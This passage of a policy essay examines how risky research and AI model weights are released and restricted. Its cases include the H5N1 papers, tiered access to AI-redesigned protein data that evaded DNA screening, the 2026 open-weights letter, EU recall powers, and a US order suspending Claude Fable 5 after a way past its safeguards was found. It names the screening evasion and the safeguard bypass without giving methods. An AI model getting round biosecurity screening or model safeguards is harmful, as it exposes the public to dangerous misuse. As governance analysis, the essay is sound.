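Nobody found a workable way to share the details only with the flu researchers who needed them. Someone would have had to decide who those researchers were, then rely on all of them to keep the secret. American law made this harder. A federal agency may have to release unclassified documents under freedom-of-information law. Export rules exempt openly published research, but a paper sent only to selected readers can lose the exemption, so sending it to a foreign scientist might require a licence. The secret was also already leaking, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011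 and many people had seen the manuscripts.

In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The following month the advisory board read revised versions and changed its advice, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both came out within three months.

The delay did bring new information, so waiting had some value in the terms of the earlier models. Fouchier's revised paper made clear, for example, that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. But the reversal doesn't show that the board had decided the details were harmless. Limited distribution had turned out to be impractical, so the board was mostly choosing between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful. The review also came after the experiments were finished and the results had begun to spread.

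### Managed access to protein data

A more recent case went better. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order is dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them. They worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins, so it is uncertain how many of the designs would have worked.

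The team told the makers of the screening software before going public, and several of them improved their products. Afterwards the tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Coordinated disclosure of this AI ability was possible because anyone who wants to turn a design into a protein usually has to order DNA from one of a small number of companies, whereas voice copying doesn't depend on a similar group of suppliers.

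The team also arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, to control access to its data and some of its code, which could help someone evade the improved software. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants must identify themselves, explain what they want the material for and sign an agreement before they receive anything. Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for a successor if IBBIS closes.

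Unlike the H5N1 scheme, this one was ready when the paper came out, and a non-profit runs it rather than a government agency. Readers can also understand the main finding without the data. But the scheme is new, and there is little public evidence of how well it keeps material from the wrong people. One careless recipient could make the data public permanently. A skilled person could also produce similar designs with publicly available tools, so the scheme mainly hinders people without that skill. It would be much harder to apply to model weights, which are valuable largely because so many people can use them.

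### Who decides, when and how

Whittlestone and Ovadya argued in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) that AI researchers needed to settle five questions about publication. The paper predates both OpenAI's full GPT-2 release and the protein work. The two biology cases show the difference that answers to these questions make.

| Question | H5N1 papers | Protein data |
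|---|---|---|
| What are the options for release? | Publish in full, or remove the methods | A public paper, with the riskiest data held back in tiers |
| When should each option apply? | The board judged the two papers without a settled rule | The hazard of each item determines its tier |
| What process leads to a decision? | A review improvised after the experiments | Applications, checks and signed agreements |
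| Who takes part? | The US board, the WHO meeting, the journals and the researchers | The researchers, *Science*, IBBIS and expert reviewers |
| Who manages and pays for it? | Nobody took on the restricted version | IBBIS, with money from Microsoft |

Whittlestone and Ovadya break the options down further into what a group releases, when, and to whom. They point out that researchers already make such choices for practical and commercial reasons, since few publish everything needed to repeat their work. They also suggest assessing some risks before the research begins, as medical ethics boards do, although this is difficult when the research is meant to produce a very general ability.

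People who disagree about publication may simply disagree about the facts. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe disagreements about how likely misuse is, whether withholding would prevent it, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Someone who thought GPT-2 harmless might still have supported delaying its release as practice for a later model. Openness also has value regardless of these questions, because secrecy can concentrate power in a few rich laboratories. An established process would make it harder for a laboratory to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself.

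In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They contacted 3,030 people, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% supported review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact." While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

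These views are compatible, since a review that let a group publish its method but keep its weights private would satisfy many of the respondents. But only 17% of those contacted took part, and people interested in the ethics of AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers think now, and no later survey seems to have asked them the same questions.

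### What laboratories hold back

Laboratories have set their own rules. In 2019 Google said it reviewed research for possible abuse before releasing it, considering among other things how unusual the work was and whether anyone could reduce the risk. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

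When OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning in 2024, it cited competitive advantage, the user's experience, and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it publishes little about how it makes its models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress in AI.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff described stricter reviews, and some said the company was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a study of weaknesses in ChatGPT, though a person close to the company said it did not block such work.

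A laboratory worried about misuse would probably behave somewhat differently from one worried about rivals. If misuse were the concern, it would withhold the details that help criminals, and might share them with vetted outsiders, as Wittmann and colleagues did. If rivals were the concern, it would withhold anything that saved them money, and would care less once they had caught up. A fixed embargo on strategic papers therefore looks commercial, since a dangerous method is usually still dangerous six months later. Hiding a model's size also looks commercial, because that information is of little use to a fraudster.

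But that test doesn't work for Anthropic's stated reason. If faster progress is itself dangerous, then anything that helps a rival is a safety problem, and the safe policy is also the profitable one. Outsiders can't tell from the policy alone which motive matters more. They can learn more from what a company does with results that would hurt it if published, such as a test in which its own model did badly.

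Companies still publish a good deal of safety research. Anthropic, for example, cites its work with AE Studio, an AI research and software company, on training methods that might make open-weight models safer, even though Anthropic releases no open-weight models itself.

### The July 2026 letter on open weights

Companies also disagree in public about what others should release. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to Kimi K3, whose performance had surprised Silicon Valley. Some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* counts 77 signatories after the first additions, and *Cui Bono*, a newsletter article on the commercial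 interests involved, reports more than 270 within two weeks.

Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse." But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and repair faults in an open model. They add that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

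Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

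Amodei disagrees with the letter about defence. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to reach people. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

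Real cases support both sides. Hugging Face's team used an open model to investigate the July attack after closed models refused its requests. On the other side, CBS News notes that because Anthropic runs Claude itself, it could detect and ban customers who had used the model in ways that might support biological weapons work. The DNA-screening case suggests defenders can sometimes act quickly in biology too, but only where they control something the attacker needs.

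Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, and many signatories would rather not pay Anthropic's prices. *Cui Bono* observes that Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation protect the investment of companies that train frontier models. In the full title of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) charges that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. These interests help explain who signed, but they aren't evidence of whether a particular model is safe to publish.

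The remaining disagreement is narrower than the publicity suggests. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." Its signatories could accept most of what Amodei proposes on testing if a failed safety test counts as a demonstration. But if harm has to happen first, the evidence will come too late to withhold open weights. Amodei doesn't say in his reply what should happen to an open model that fails.

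Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept in *Beyond the Binary* that released weights can't be recalled, but they reject a simple choice between open and closed models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

### European powers over models

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the market availability of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

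This power still applies to developers who publish their models' weights. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which is presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act also covers foreign developers who offer a model in the EU, though a fine may be hard to collect from a company with no business there.

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, the products built on models. It means any measure that aims to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. A provider of open weights could end its own supply, tell known customers to stop using the weights and ask hosting sites to remove copies. But Article 93 is addressed only to the provider, so it does not cover others who hold copies.

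### American export rules

US export law can require a licence before someone sends technology abroad or gives it to a foreigner inside the country, but it generally doesn't cover information or software already published for anyone to use and pass on. An export rule can therefore restrict how a company shares weights it has kept secret, but usually doesn't apply to weights it has published.

A rule of January 2025 took the same approach, requiring licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempting published weights. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

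The regulation that removed it introduced new controls on computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. Chips seem a more practical target because they are physical and few companies make the best ones. Restricting them affects a model before anyone can publish it, but doesn't help with a model that already exists. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

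The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. It also covered Mythos 5 and, as Kahn (2026) reported, foreigners living in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export powers for this purpose. Its legal basis is uncertain because customers never receive the model itself. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had advised that selling remote computing capacity was not in itself an export.

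Anthropic complied, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow way past the safeguards did not justify "recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. That demand is reasonable, though it came from the company subject to the directive. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, contends that Anthropic made much the same case in June as the open-weights letter did in July.

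The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The government could obtain both the shutdown and the commitments because one company in its jurisdiction held the weights.

Officials could in principle extend export controls to open models. An article in Just Security argues against this on the grounds that developers would have to check every recipient, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

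### Free speech and stopping publication

In the United States, the First Amendment also restricts government orders that block publication in advance. Courts presume that these orders are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

The government did better at first against *The Progressive*, the magazine that had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates. In March 1979 a federal judge blocked the article. He reasoned, much as the economists did about irreversible decisions, that a mistaken ban would limit freedom of the press for a while, but mistaken permission might contribute to nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. The order did not bind others who could work out the secret, and six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published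 the article.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules treated such programs as weapons. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in *Bernstein* that the source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

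The same reasoning may not cover model weights. The judges in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, although researchers do study them and publish what they find. A court might treat weights more like a machine than an essay, but a paper describing how to train the model would still have strong protection. In that case, the government could block the weights more easily than the knowledge needed to reproduce them.

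### Weights already copied abroad

Suppose an American company publishes a model's weights and people in twenty countries download them. If a government then decides that the model is dangerous, its options depend on whom it can punish.

| Power | Whom it can bind | Effect on copies already abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU request to withdraw or recall | The provider, if it offers the model in the EU | Ends official supply, and may lead hosting sites to remove copies |
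| US export licence | The company sending the weights, before publication | Usually none, because the weights are now published |
| US court order against publication | The publisher and those working with it | None on people outside the court's reach |
| Copyright notice, as in the Claude Code leak | Sites that host matching copies | Removes copies from sites that comply |
| Sanctions or liability for hosting | Companies that do business in the country | Deters large hosts and business users, but not private ones |

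Governments have begun to talk about the last of these. Lawfare reports proposals to hold American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions are "on the table." Even vague threats could deter companies. According to LeMagIT, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote a week before the open-weights letter that the United States did not need to ban Chinese open models, because agencies could issue guidance that created enough legal risk to make regulated companies back away. Such guidance would deter a bank or a hospital, but hardly anyone who wanted the model for crime. It could still matter for the largest models, because few people can run them without renting a data centre.

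No government appears to have ordered the recall of published model weights, but regulators have ordered companies to destroy models they held themselves. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell others to delete images and any algorithms built from them. Such orders can work when a company knows who has the copies.

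Italy came closest to testing a legal power against an open model. In January 2025 its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. The order concerned personal data, so it didn't require anyone to remove the weights of R1. Italians could still download them and run the smaller versions on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.
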